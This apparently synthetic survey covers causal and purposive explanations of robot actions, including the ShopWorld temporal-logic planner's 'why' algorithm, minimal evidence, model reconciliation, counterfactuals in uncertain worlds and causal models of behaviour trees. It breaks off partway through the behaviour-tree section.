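# Causal and purposive explanation of robot behaviour: explaining past actions and predicting future ones

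## Explaining a robot's action by cause and by purpose

An explanation of a robot's behaviour is an answer to why the robot did what it did. Engineers want explanations when they look for a fault, investigators when they reconstruct an accident, and people near a robot when it does something they did not expect. A causal explanation identifies the factor in the robot or its surroundings that produced the action, where changing that factor would have changed the action. A purposive explanation identifies the objective the action served. Philosophers also call this a teleological explanation, from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal.

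A household robot has the job of returning a child's ball to a basket. Its camera registers the ball rolling into the left corner of the room, and the robot drives there. A parent asks, "Why did you go there?" The robot could answer, "Because my camera registered the ball rolling into that corner," or "To find the ball." Both answers may be true, but the parent can draw different conclusions from them. "To find the ball" directly implies that the robot would have gone to the right corner if the ball had rolled there. The camera answer would also be true of a robot that inspects any corner where something moves, and that robot would go to a corner if a cat ran there.

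*Explaining in Time* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2021) uses nearly the same example: someone who knows the purpose also knows that the robot would search the opposite corner if the ball were there. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already split "why?" into "how come?", which asks for a process, and "what for?", which asks for a reason. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) repeats Dennett's illustration that physical processes made planets round for no reason, whereas ball bearings are round because designers wanted them to be. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai and Nagai, 2021) applies the split to a robot that goes to the pantry for a cold drink when its owner expected it to go to the refrigerator. "Your younger brother drank it this morning" answers "how come?", and the plan to have a cold drink ready for later answers "what for?".

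### The vocabulary

Much of the research describes a robot's situation as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of step-by-step decisions with uncertain outcomes. It has a set of states (where the robot is, where it last detected the ball, how full the battery is) and a set of actions (drive left, drive right, grasp). A transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means this probability depends only on the present state and action, so anything from the past that still matters, such as the corner where the ball disappeared, has to be part of the state.

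A policy is the rule, written or learned, by which the robot chooses an action a in each situation s, written a = π(s). A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that the robot went through, or could have gone through. The objective is what the robot's actions are chosen to bring about or avoid, and it includes constraints and norms. Designers often write the objective as a reward, a number for each step, such as +10 when the ball drops into the basket and −1 for each step of driving. The best policy is then the one with the highest expected sum of rewards.

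Reward alone is a poor explanation. Sakai and Nagai point out that inspecting a learned policy shows which action the system takes in which state, and that the only reason the agent can then give is that the action should maximise cumulative reward. That reason would apply equally to driving left, driving right or standing still, so the parent needs the objective explained in terms of balls and corners.

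*Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) sorts the questions people ask robots by Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's "ladder of causation", whose rungs are seeing, doing and imagining. Suppose the child mostly plays beside a floor lamp, so the ball mostly ends up near it. An observer on the first rung, who only watches, will find that the robot usually drives towards the lamp. This is written as P(y | x), the probability of the drive given the lamp's position.

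An intervention means setting one variable by hand, leaving the rest as it was, to see what changes. The notation is P(y | do(x)). For example, the robot still drives to the ball if the parent carries the lamp to the other corner, but it follows the ball if the parent moves that in view of the camera.

A counterfactual states what would have happened had something been different. Yesterday the ball was on the left and the robot drove left. A counterfactual question is whether the robot would have driven right on that same trip, with the same battery charge and the same chair in the way, had the ball been on the right. Nobody can rerun the trip, so the answer has to come from a model of how the robot chooses. Marfil and colleagues place the question "Why did I do this instead of that?" on this top rung.

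Miller gives an informal version of the best-known formal definition of a cause, by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. It has three conditions: the cause and the event must both have occurred, the event would not have occurred if the cause had been different, and the cause must contain nothing superfluous. The ball's position meets all three. The lamp's position fails the second, because the event would still have occurred if the lamp had been moved. The ball's and lamp's positions together fail the third, because the lamp's position is superfluous.

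### Why a purpose is a causal claim

Purpose looks like an odd sort of cause, since the ball's recovery still lies in the future when the robot sets off. The philosopher Larry Wright dealt with this in 1976 in a formula that Trusted (1987), in *Teleological Explanations*, reproduces. A system S does B for the sake of G if and only if:

- B tends to bring about G, and
- B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

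"The robot drove into the left corner to find the ball" means that it drove there because doing so tends to recover the ball. "Because" here means "is brought about by the fact that", so a purposive explanation is a claim about what produced the action and can be false like any other causal claim. Suppose the robot's left wheel sticks, so it always swings into the left corner, and the ball happens to be there. Driving that way does tend to recover the ball, but the robot would have swung left even with no ball in the room, so the purposive explanation is false.

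A behaviour's tendency to produce a result can cause that behaviour when the process behind it is sensitive to consequences. Lombrozo and Carey (2006), in *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*, list natural selection, operant conditioning and human intention as such processes. A robot can meet this condition in two ways. A planner may compute where each possible drive would lead and choose the one that ends with the ball. Or rewards during training may have strengthened drives towards balls because those drives ended at the basket. The trained robot need not represent recovering the ball while it drives, so "to find the ball" may describe its training more accurately than its current computation.

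*Wright on teleological descriptions of goal-directed behavior* (1983) raises the objection that Wright's analysis cannot account for some behaviour directed at impossible goals. If someone has pocketed the ball, driving to the corner no longer tends to recover it, yet "to find the ball" still seems the right explanation of the drive. A fairly natural repair for robots is to apply the formula to the robot's own model of the room, so that the robot drives to the corner because its model predicts that it will find a ball there. The explainer must then know what the model contains, and it is disputed whether a purpose ascribed from outside would be enough instead.

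The psychologists Lombrozo and Carey tested whether ordinary people hear purposive answers as causal. They gave 36 Harvard undergraduates short stories. In one, Sally enlarges the caves in her park, and the students judged whether "because larger caves produce audible echoes" answers the question of why the caves are large. When the story's character had made the change for the sake of its effect, 86% accepted such answers. When the character had only noticed that the altered things were popular, without knowing that the effect made them so, 50% did. When the change was an accident, 17% did. Acceptance did not differ significantly between stories about artefacts, parts of animals and natural objects such as caves.

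So people mostly reject a purpose that played no causal part, as Wright would expect. His account does not fully explain the 50%, and a later experiment in the series suggests that generality also matters. When people read a story of the "popular" type alone, 58% accepted the purposive answer, compared with 81% when they had first read two similar stories. Lombrozo and Carey conclude that people value explanations for information they can use to predict or intervene in new cases, an idea they call "Explanation for Export". None of the stories involved a robot, so the results bear on what people take a purposive answer to mean but do not show whether such an answer helps them predict what a machine will do.

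### What the person asking wants to know

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that explanations are contrastive, selected and social. A contrastive question has the form "why this and not that?", and people often leave the "that", called the foil, unspoken. The parent's "Why did you go there?" might mean "and not to the right corner" or "and not stay on the charger". "To find the ball" explains why the robot left the charger but not why it chose that corner over the right one, since it would have been searching for the ball in either corner. To understand the choice of corner, the parent needs to know that the ball rolled left, so the camera answer is the useful one.

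A foil is easy to confuse with a counterfactual. A foil is an outcome that did not happen (the robot in the right corner), while a counterfactual in the causal sense changes the cause (the ball in the right corner). Some philosophers disagree that all why-questions have a foil, and hold that a question asked purely out of curiosity calls for the whole causal chain.

According to Miller, people rarely want the whole causal chain; they select one or two causes from many. The robot needed a charged battery and a dry floor to make the trip, but neither belongs in the answer. A statistic such as "I go left on nine trips out of ten" will not satisfy the parent unless the robot also gives a cause of the pattern.

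Explanations are social because the explainer fits them to what the person receiving them already believes. A parent who knows the robot's job but didn't see the ball roll needs to know what the robot's camera detected, while a visitor who saw the ball but doesn't know the robot's job needs to know the purpose of its action. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) applies these properties to robots that plan. The foil, the alternative to which the robot's plan is compared, can be any plan that fits the person's understanding of the robot, and the explanation is tailored to that understanding.

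### The standards of "Explaining in Time"

Miller allows that when the aim is to win trust, persuading someone that a decision was right might sometimes matter more than conveying its true cause. Arnold and colleagues take the opposite view for robots that move among people. They want explanations to be causal, purposive, accurate, relevant and timely.

A causal explanation, in their sense, covers the processes inside the system and the picture of the world on which it acted. It is most clearly useful when something goes wrong. If the robot comes back without the ball, the gripper may have failed, or the robot may have let go because it wrongly registered an instruction to drop it, and these faults need different repairs. For a purposive explanation, they require that the stated plan correspond to the robot's internal operation and show how the task relates to other tasks, so that a person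 can tell how the robot would act in other situations.

An explanation is accurate here if it is faithful, meaning that it describes the process that produced the action. A post hoc explanation is built afterwards from the robot's behaviour, without access to that process, so it should not be presented as the robot's reason. An accurate explanation can cite one real cause and omit twenty others, and the cause to cite is the one most relevant to the explainee.

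Time limits are another reason to keep explanations short. People in a hospital corridor can't wait for a detailed account of a robot's architecture, so a delivery robot may do best to announce only the floor it is heading for. Explaining also uses computing time that the task may need. Arnold and colleagues propose a short first reply with detail on request, and they built a planner with objectives written in temporal logic to show how that could work.

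Besides cause and purpose, they require an explanation to refer to norms. Their example is a robot with a low battery that stays where it is because a child is blocking the charging station. Unless the explanation mentions the child and the rule against risking a collision, an onlooker sees only a robot that failed to recharge. The norm must actually guide the system. They consider it manipulative for a machine to say "I'm just trying to help" if nothing in it corresponds to helping. They also distinguish explanation by norms from justification, which Miller defines as giving grounds for thinking a decision good, whether or not those grounds produced it.

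### The flagpole and the two tests

Accuracy matters partly because a reliable pattern is not enough to explain something. Arnold and colleagues apply a stock philosophical example of this to robots. Given the angle of the sun, we can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, or the shadow's length from the pole's height. But the pole's height explains the shadow's length, not the other way round.

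The example counts against the theory of Carl Hempel, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* treats as the start of the modern debate. Hempel held that we explain an event by deducing it from true premises that include a law of nature, which shows that the event was to be expected. Both calculations fit that description, but intervening shows how they differ. Sawing a metre off the pole shortens the shadow, while covering the shadow with an awning leaves the pole unchanged. In the robot's case, the architecture that produces the behaviour corresponds to the pole. The observer who predicts the drive from the lamp relies on a good correlation that is not causal, so the prediction fails when someone moves the lamp.

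*The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (Van Fraassen, 1980) describes a tower that casts a long shadow over a terrace. A housemaid says the owner built it to exactly that height so that its shadow would cover the terrace at every sunset. If she is right, the shadow does explain the height. Wright's formula allows this without backward causation, because the owner's plan came before the tower. Likewise, "to find the ball" explains the robot's drive only if something in the robot or its training played the same role as the owner's plan.

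Arnold and colleagues ask for "causal fidelity and prospective reliability", which call for separate tests. To test whether an explanation is faithful, one changes the cause given in the explanation, such as the stored position of the ball, and checks whether the behaviour changes accordingly. To test whether it helps people predict the robot in a new situation, one shows them an unfamiliar room, asks where the robot will go, and measures how much more often they are right with the explanation than without it. This difference is called the predictive gain. An explanation can pass one test and fail the other. A printout of every number in a learned policy is faithful, but no parent could predict anything from it. The lamp rule predicts well in the old room even though it is not faithful. The new room should have the lamp and ball in different corners, because if they share a corner, a correct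 prediction supports both explanations equally.

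## Proofs for planners with written objectives

Both tests are easiest to pass when designers write a robot's objectives as formulas and a planner, a program that searches for the best course of action, works out the robot's behaviour from them. Anyone explaining an action can then read the objectives directly and rerun the planner to find out what the robot would have done otherwise. *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) presents an algorithm that answers "why" questions in this way. Arnold and colleagues use the algorithm to show that their standards can be met at least in a simple case.

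The running example is ShopWorld, a simulated shop that sells a pair of glasses and a watch. A robot shopping there for its owner can pick up an item, put it down, buy it or leave. Its goal is to leave with as many items as possible, but a stronger rule forbids leaving with anything it has not paid for. In the original, the robot can afford either item but not both. For concreteness, suppose the glasses cost 30, the watch costs 50 and the robot has 60 in cash.

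### Writing the objectives down

Linear temporal logic is a formal language for statements about what happens over time. It starts from facts that are true or false at each step, such as leftStore or holding(watch), and joins them with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). It then adds four operators:

- Xφ, "next": φ is true at the next step.
- Gφ, "always": φ is true now and at every later step.
- Fφ, "eventually": φ is true now or at some later step.
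- φ U ψ, "until": φ stays true until ψ becomes true, and ψ does become true.

For each item x in the shop, the robot has these two objectives:

F(holding(x) ∧ leftStore)

G¬(holding(x) ∧ ¬bought(x) ∧ leftStore)

The upper formula means that the robot is at some point outside the shop with x in its gripper. The lower one means that it is never outside the shop with an x it has not bought. Arnold and colleagues add counting to the logic, so that each item left behind or stolen counts as a separate violation. Without the count, a robot that could not bring both items would have failed completely and have no reason to bring just one.

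The planner handles formulas that are safe or co-safe. A formula is safe if every violation is certain after a finite number of steps. The rule against shoplifting is safe, because once the robot is outside with unpaid glasses, nothing it does later can undo the violation. A formula is co-safe if every success is certain after a finite number of steps, as when the robot has left with the watch. "Hold something again and again for ever", GF holding(x), is neither. However long we watch, the robot may still stop picking things up, or start. (The formal definitions in the 2020 paper swap the two terms, although its examples use them correctly.)

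Objectives can conflict, so each has a priority and a weight. The planner compares violations at the highest priority first and uses lower priorities only to break ties. Arnold and colleagues give the example of a party, where nobody would kill a guest to avoid having to remember their name, no matter how many names they might forget. Among objectives of equal priority, the weights determine how much each violation counts, so two violations of weight 1 count as much as one of weight 2. In ShopWorld, the rule against shoplifting has the higher priority and all the weights are 1. With 60 in cash, the robot's main options rank as follows, from best to worst.

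| What the robot does | Items stolen | Items left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the glasses and leaves | 0 | 1 |
| Buys the watch and leaves | 0 | 1 |
| Leaves with nothing | 0 | 2 |
| Buys one item and takes the other unpaid | 1 | 0 |
| Takes both unpaid | 2 | 0 |

### How the planner finds the best trajectory

Whether the robot has kept a rule can depend on its whole history, but a Markov decision process uses only the present state. The planner therefore turns each formula into a finite state machine, which changes state as events happen. The machine for "never steal the glasses" starts in "no theft so far" and moves to "theft" if the robot is outside with unpaid glasses. The machine for "leave with the watch" moves from "not yet" to "done".

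The planner then forms the product of the shop and the machines, in which each state consists of the situation in the shop and the current state of every machine. The machines record everything about the past that matters to the objectives, so the next decision depends only on the current product state and standard methods apply. Kasenberg and colleagues use value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it.

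The rewards come from the machines. Let Sat(s) be a list with one entry per formula: +1 for a goal achieved, −1 for a rule broken and 0 otherwise. The reward for moving from s to s′ is

R(s, s′) = Sat(s′) − Sat(s).

When these rewards are added up along a trajectory, the intermediate terms cancel and leave Sat at the end minus Sat at the start. The trajectory with the best total is the one that ends with the best value of Sat. Suppose Sat's entries stand for the glasses goal, the watch goal, the glasses rule and the watch rule. Buying the glasses and leaving ends at (1, 0, 0, 0). Buying the glasses and stealing the watch ends at (1, 1, 0, −1). The rules have priority, so the planner compares the last two entries first and chooses to buy the glasses and leave.

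### The algorithm for "Why ψ?"

A person asks "Why ψ?", where ψ is a formula about the robot's trajectory. Suppose the robot bought the glasses and left. The algorithm has three steps.

1. **Is ψ true?** "Why didn't you buy anything?" presupposes that the robot bought nothing. That is false, so the reply is "I bought the glasses."
2. **Could ψ have been false?** The planner runs again with ¬ψ as its only objective. If even this run cannot make ψ false, nothing could have. "Why didn't you buy everything?" ends here, because the two items cost 80, and the robot replies that buying everything was impossible.
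3. **What is the best trajectory in which ψ is false?** The algorithm adds ¬ψ to the robot's objectives at a priority above all the others and plans again. The result makes ψ false at the least cost to the real objectives, and the algorithm compares its violations with those of the actual trajectory.

The question "Why did you not leave the store while holding everything?" reaches the third step, because the robot could have stolen something. In the planner's alternative, the robot picks up both items, pays for the watch and walks out. The robot replies that it could have done so, but that this "would have broken more important rules". If the person asks how, it lists the actions. If asked which rules, it cites the unpaid glasses, and if asked why that would be worse, it says that leaving with them is worse than leaving without the watch. The program keeps the comparison in memory, so it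 can answer these follow-up questions without planning again.

A single alternative is enough for the proof. Let τ be the actual trajectory and τ′ the best trajectory in which ψ is false. If τ′ is worse than τ, then so is every other trajectory in which ψ is false, since none is better than τ′, and so no optimal plan could have made ψ false. A person who suspects that there was a better alternative can ask about it, and the same procedure applies.

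Sometimes τ and τ′ are equally good. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a robot is asked, "Why did you buy the glasses?" It replies that it could have bought the watch instead without breaking more important rules. Because the objectives have equal weights, they explain why the robot bought one item but not why it chose the glasses. Something else in the program determined that choice, perhaps the order in which it lists the actions, and the explanation omits it. If the owner gave the goal of bringing the watch a weight of 2, the robot would buy the watch and the objectives would explain the choice.

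### Minimal evidence

Someone who was not in the shop may want proof that the robot kept or broke a rule. Kasenberg and colleagues define minimal evidence that a trajectory fails a formula as the smallest set of facts about particular time steps in the trajectory that proves the failure, whatever else was true.

In a version of the shop with one item, the robot picks the item up, buys it and leaves, which gives four steps numbered 0 to 3. Take the formula F(leftStore ∧ onShelf), "the robot left while the item was on the shelf". Showing that it is false takes one fact for every step:

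- At step 0 the item was still on the shelf, so the fact has to be that the robot had not left.
- At steps 1 and 2 the robot was in the shop with the item in its gripper, so either "had not left" or "not on the shelf" will do.
- At step 3 the robot had left, so the fact has to be that the item was not on the shelf.

The evidence contains four facts and has four equally small versions. Proving a theft is easier because it only requires showing that, at one step, the robot was outside, was holding the glasses and had not bought them. The program stores this evidence, but the robot's spoken replies do not yet use it.

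Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, connect such evidence to the changes that would reverse the verdict. In their example, a delivery robot must eventually serve every request and must charge immediately after every low-battery signal. In a two-step trajectory, it receives a request at each step, delivers nothing, and gets a low-battery signal at the second step. The signal alone proves a violation, because there is no third step in which to charge. Adding a delivery at the second step and removing the signal could reverse the verdict.

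Fionda and colleagues prove that the two kinds of explanation determine each other. Each minimal proof of the verdict contains at least one fact from every minimal set of changes that would reverse it, and each such set contains at least one fact from every minimal proof. The low-battery signal belongs to every set of changes that would turn this violation into success, so it is a complete proof by itself. However, their method explains the verdict on a trajectory and doesn't explain why the robot chose that trajectory. The definition allows any change to the record, even one that is physically impossible or that the robot could not choose, such as the battery not being low.

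### Predicting the next shopping trip

Now the owner sends the same robot to the same shop with 80 in cash. Its objectives imply that it will buy both items, since they cost 30 + 50 = 80 and buying them violates none of its objectives. With 20 it can afford neither. It could steal both, but one theft counts as worse than any number of missing items, so it will leave with nothing.

The objectives give a prediction for every amount of cash. Below 30 the robot buys nothing, from 30 to 49 it buys the glasses, from 50 to 79 it buys one item, though the objectives don't determine which, and from 80 it buys both. Someone who had only watched the first trip might expect the robot to pick up the glasses, buy them and leave again. With 80, this prediction leaves out the watch, which the robot can also afford. With 20, the purchase would fail, and a robot that repeated the sequence anyway would leave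 with unpaid glasses.

The robot's replies carry less information than the formulas. When it says that one unpaid item is worse than one missing item, the listener does not learn that the ranking holds for any number of missing items. That would matter if stealing one voucher let the robot buy ten things. The English can also distort an objective. The dialogue system turns the goal of leaving with as many items as possible into "I must leave the store while holding everything". A listener who takes this literally may conclude that a robot with 60 in cash is bound to fail and has no reason to buy anything.

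Arnold and colleagues write only that their work "may begin to help" people predict how the robot will serve the same objectives elsewhere. This caution is fair, because the people who read these dialogues in the study rated the explanations but did not predict the robot's actions.

People can also ask what the robot would have done if its objectives had been different. In *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019), the user can begin such a question with "suppose". If the user says to suppose that the robot did not have to leave while holding everything, and then asks what it would have done, it replies that it would have left the store and broken no rules. This intervention on the robot's objectives shows that the purchase served only the removed goal. If the user instead supposed away the rule against shoplifting, the robot would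 leave with both items without paying, because no remaining objective would make it pay. Users can guess the answer before asking, to test their own understanding before the next trip.

The user can then make the change permanent by saying "make it so". The published forms of "suppose" cover only the robot's rules, so a user cannot ask what the robot would do with 80 in cash, although the planner could work that out just as easily. New rules take priority over old ones, so removing a rule and later restoring it can change what the robot does. If the owner removes the goal of leaving with everything and later restores it by saying "you must leave the store while holding everything", the goal will outrank the rule against shoplifting, and the robot will steal on the next trip with too little cash. Kasenberg and colleagues mention, as future work, letting the user choose a new rule's priority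 and allowing only trusted users to remove rules.

### Why the explanation is accurate, and where it stops

The explanation is faithful by construction because it cites the formulas the planner optimised, and the same planner produced the alternative used for comparison. No separate model is needed to infer the robot's reasons. Deleting the rule that the explanation cites changes the behaviour as the explanation implies.

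This guarantee covers the robot's decision but not what happens afterwards, so if the gripper drops the glasses, the formulas do not explain why. The guarantee also requires that the robot choose its actions by planning from the formulas. Many robots instead run on behaviour trees, which are hand-built hierarchies of conditions and actions, and their goal may exist only in the designer's mind.

The proof in the third step relies on a deterministic world, in which each action has exactly one result, and a robot that knows all these results in advance. If the shop assistant sometimes refused a sale, "buy the glasses" would lead to several trajectories, and the algorithm could not compare a single τ′ with τ. The planner can handle chance, but explaining its choices is difficult, particularly when the robot chose well and had bad luck. Mistaken beliefs cause a different problem. A robot that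 wrongly believes the watch costs 90 will give a faithful account of why it bought the glasses, but the account will mislead anyone who knows the true price and doesn't know that the robot is mistaken.

Computing time is another obstacle, because it grows exponentially with the number of objectives. A shop with ten items needs twenty formulas. If the machine for each formula has two states, the twenty machines can have up to 2²⁰ combinations of states, about a million, for every situation in the shop. In the poster version of their 2020 paper, Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz call the planner "impractical for nontrivial domains".

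When the algorithm stops at the second step, the owner learns that buying everything was impossible, but not that the robot was 20 short. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2019) offers a method for finding such a cause. The method removes details from the task until a plan exists, and lists the subgoals that every plan for the simpler task must reach. It then restores the details and looks for the first subgoal that has become unreachable. In the paper's example, a taxi service tells a customer it cannot carry her and three friends in one car. Any plan for the trip has to pass through a state with three passengers in the taxi, and a new city rule allows only two. In ShopWorld, one would leave out money. Every plan for buying everything then reaches a point at which the robot has bought both items, and once money is restored, 60 is not enough to get there.

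The algorithm also lacks a model of the explainee. Its minimal evidence suits someone who understands the formula perfectly and saw none of the trip. An owner who watched the whole trip but thought the robot had 80 in its wallet would need a very different answer.

### Three other answers to "why this action?"

Many planning systems use causal links to explain an action by the later action it enables. A causal link (A, e, B) means that action A brings about the fact e, action B needs e, and nothing in between undoes e. "The robot picked up the glasses so that it could buy them" expresses such a link. Causal links are quick to compute, but Lindner and Olz show in *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links* that they can give absurd explanations.

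In their main example, a robot has to serve a coke from the fridge and make sure that there is always coke in the fridge. The fridge holds one coke, so the robot can refill it only when it is empty. Serving the coke empties the fridge, which enables the refill. This link is usually worded as the robot serving the coke in order to refill the fridge, which turns a side effect into a purpose. Following the links one step further gives the claim that serving the coke achieves the goal of having coke in the fridge.

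In other cases a link is missing or there are too many. If a robot passes too close to someone and says sorry, no link connects the apology with the offence, because saying sorry has no preconditions. If a robot serves coffee with a glass of water, serving either drink achieves the goal of having served a drink, so the links do not show which one it served for that purpose.

Lindner and Olz therefore add a counterfactual test. A fact demands an action if, had the fact been false at that moment, the robot could have skipped the action and still reached the goal using only later steps. Had there still been coke in the fridge, the robot would not have needed to refill it, so the empty fridge demands the refill. In the same way, the offence demands the apology. The test also makes the explanation depend on the goal. When a robot carries a chair from the office to the hallway and the goal is to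 have a chair in the hallway, the chair's position in the office only enables the action. When the goal is to clear the office, its position demands the action. A listener who knows whether the position enables or demands the action can tell whether the robot would have had any reason to move a chair that was in the kitchen.

Lindner and Olz prove that deciding whether a fact demands an action is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every long plan, but this hardly matters for a short plan. Their TIAGo robot, a wheeled machine with one arm, asked someone to open a laboratory door, drove through and asked for the door to be closed again. Computing all the explanations took 120 milliseconds. The coffee problem and the problem of chaining links together remain open.

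A planner can justify its plan by showing that the alternative a person has in mind would make the plan worse. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that turns this alternative, called the foil, into a constraint, adds it to the planning problem and plans again, so that the person can compare the two plans. The method can express seven types of question, including questions about timing. Together, the seven types cover about 90% of the 168 questions that 15 people asked about sample plans.

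The example warehouse has six shelves connected in a ring, and a robot called Jerry carries a pallet from shelf 3 to shelf 6 by way of shelves 4 and 5. A user asks why Jerry drives from shelf 4 to shelf 5. The planner then has to find a plan without that drive. If Jerry still carries the pallet, it must go the other way round the ring, which takes 16 time units instead of 9.

This is close to the third step of the ShopWorld algorithm, but Krarup and colleagues do not assume that the original plan was the best. Real planners often return plans that are good but not optimal, so a user's constraint sometimes leads to a better plan, and the user may end up rejecting the robot's. This cannot happen in ShopWorld, because the robot plans optimally. However, the user in ShopWorld learns which rule the alternative would break, whereas a user who is shown a longer travel time learns only that the alternative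 would take longer.

Krarup and colleagues note that a constraint that produces a satisfactory plan in one case may not do so from another starting point or for another goal, which limits the method's use for prediction. A user who has learned that the detour takes 16 units on this delivery may still know little about the next one. Krarup and colleagues separate local questions, about one decision, from global ones, about how the system decides in general. They report that when engineers automated drilling with a planner, users at first mostly asked global questions to check the model, then asked about particular actions once they trusted it. Someone who meets a robot for the first time may also need answers to global questions.

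*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) addresses cases where a person's model of the task differs from the robot's, for example because it lacks a fact. A plan that is optimal in the robot's model may then look wasteful or wrong to the person. The explanation is a change to the person's model that makes the plan optimal there too.

Chakraborti and colleagues use the example of the Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Its plan for moving a block is to pick up the block, tuck, drive and put the block down. An observer who does not know about the risk sees no reason for the tuck. The shortest sufficient explanation is that driving requires a tucked arm. They call this a minimally complete explanation, the smallest correction to the person's model that makes the plan optimal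 in that model. They find it by searching through possible corrections, starting from what the person believes.

The shortest explanation of one plan can leave an observer with wrong expectations about the next. Here it omits that driving also requires a lowered torso and that tucking this robot's arm lowers the torso. The observer can accept the plan without knowing either fact. But if the robot later stands with its arm tucked and its torso raised, the observer will expect it to drive off at once, when it will actually lower its torso first. Chakraborti and colleagues also define a stricter kind of explanation, called monotonic, after which nothing the observer learns about the robot's model can make the same plan look wrong again. In this example, a monotonic explanation has to add that tucking the arm lowers the torso. Otherwise, an observer who later learned that driving requires a lowered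 torso would think the plan lacked a step.

Model reconciliation includes a model of the explainee, which ShopWorld lacks. The robot would tell the owner who thought it had 80 that it had 60. However, the explainee's model is hard to obtain. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot already has it, in the same formal language as its own, and that the person can find optimal plans as well as the robot can. Even then, there may be several shortest explanations. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value some of them more than others, although they are equivalent in theory.

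### Uncertain worlds

Work since 2024 has begun to drop the assumption that the world is predictable and fully known. *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies* (Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg, 2024) considers a robot that searches a grid for a missing person and gets unreliable readings when it comes close to them. The robot earns 500 points for finding the person and 3 for visiting a place the user marked as interesting. The user can draw another path and ask why the robot did not take it.

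In one simulated search, the user's path, which visits the marked place and then goes straight to the person, would have scored 334 points against the robot's 270. But the user drew it after learning where the person was, so Kraske and colleagues compare the two over all the places where the person might have been. They measure how often each succeeds, counting early success for more. For finding the person, the robot's policy gets 0.731 and the user's path 0.296. For visiting the marked place, the robot's policy gets 0.036 and the user's path 0.684. Weighted by the points, the totals are about 366 for the robot and 150 for the user.

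This is the nearest counterpart to the ShopWorld comparison in an uncertain world, because it shows what the alternative gains and loses on each objective. It also accounts for bad luck by judging the choice on what the robot could have known. But it is somewhat unfair to the user, because the robot's policy reacts to new readings while the drawn path stays fixed, and a real rescuer would change course. Kraske and colleagues acknowledge this, and they leave translating the figures into plain language to later work.

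Other methods look for the smallest change that would have led to a better result. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) describes work by Kobialka and colleagues, who look for the smallest changes to a strategy that would make it reach desirable states with high probability. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) adds a guarantee for the case where the probabilities themselves are uncertain. It starts from a trajectory whose total reward fell below a threshold λ. Its algorithm finds the smallest number of the robot's actions that a policy must change for its expected reward to reach λ, even under the least favourable model that is still possible. An engineer can learn from this, for example, that changing two decisions would have been enough to rescue a failed trip, but not why the robot made the decisions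 it did.

*Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) also uses temporal logic, but with probabilities. Its program, PriTL, learns formulas that distinguish policies. For instance, a formula could specify at least a 0.9 probability of reaching the exit without touching a shelf, which one robot satisfies and another does not. A person could use it to predict how the two robots will differ. But PriTL learns the formula from the robots' behaviour, so neither robot necessarily has it as an objective.

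## Simulation tests of causal models of the controller

The ShopWorld planner can explain its actions with the formulas it optimises, but many robots have no written objectives. An explainer can still turn such a robot's control program into a causal model, change a value in the model and check whether the robot would have acted differently. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) does this for behaviour trees. Other researchers learn a causal model of the task from thousands of simulated attempts.

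### Two definitions

A structural causal model has a set of variables and, for each variable, a function that computes its value from its direct causes. Arrows from causes to effects form a graph without loops. Some causes may be hidden, and the general definition in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* gives these a probability distribution, P(U). For example, a delivery robot's battery level B after a drive might be

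B = A − U × L,

where A is the level at the start, L is the distance in hundreds of metres and U is the charge it uses per hundred metres, which nobody measures.

The intervention do(L = 3) fixes the distance at 300 metres and removes any arrow into L in the graph. To predict a future drive, one combines the intervention with P(U). To answer a counterfactual about a past drive, one first infers U from the observed result. If the battery fell from 35% to 15% over 500 metres, U was 4, so if that drive had been 300 metres, the battery would have ended at 35 − 4 × 3 = 23%.

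In a behaviour tree, a signal called the tick enters at the top at regular intervals and passes down through the nested conditions and actions from left to right. A condition returns success or failure, and an action can also return "running". Inner nodes called sequences and fallbacks pass the tick to their children in order. A sequence stops at the first child that does not succeed, and a fallback stops at the first that does not fail.

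Suppose a hospital's delivery robot runs on a fallback with three branches:

1. If the battery is below 20%, drive to the charger and charge.
2. If the robot is in its dock, the battery is below 50% and the order is not urgent, charge to 80%.
3. Drive on with the delivery.

The robot is in its dock with its battery at 35% when an urgent order comes in. The battery is above 20% and the urgent order rules out the top-up, so the robot sets off. After 500 metres the battery is at 15%, and the robot abandons the delivery and drives to the charger. A nurse asks why it didn't carry on.

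### From the tree to a causal graph

The method of Love and colleagues gives every node in the tree one variable for whether it ran and another for what it returned. Action nodes also get a variable for the decision made there. The rules of the tree determine the arrows between variables. A parent's result depends on its children's results. The leftmost child runs whenever its parent runs, and whether each other child runs depends on the result of the sibling to its left. In the hospital robot, "drive on" runs only if the top-up branch fails, and that branch runs only if the low-battery branch fails.

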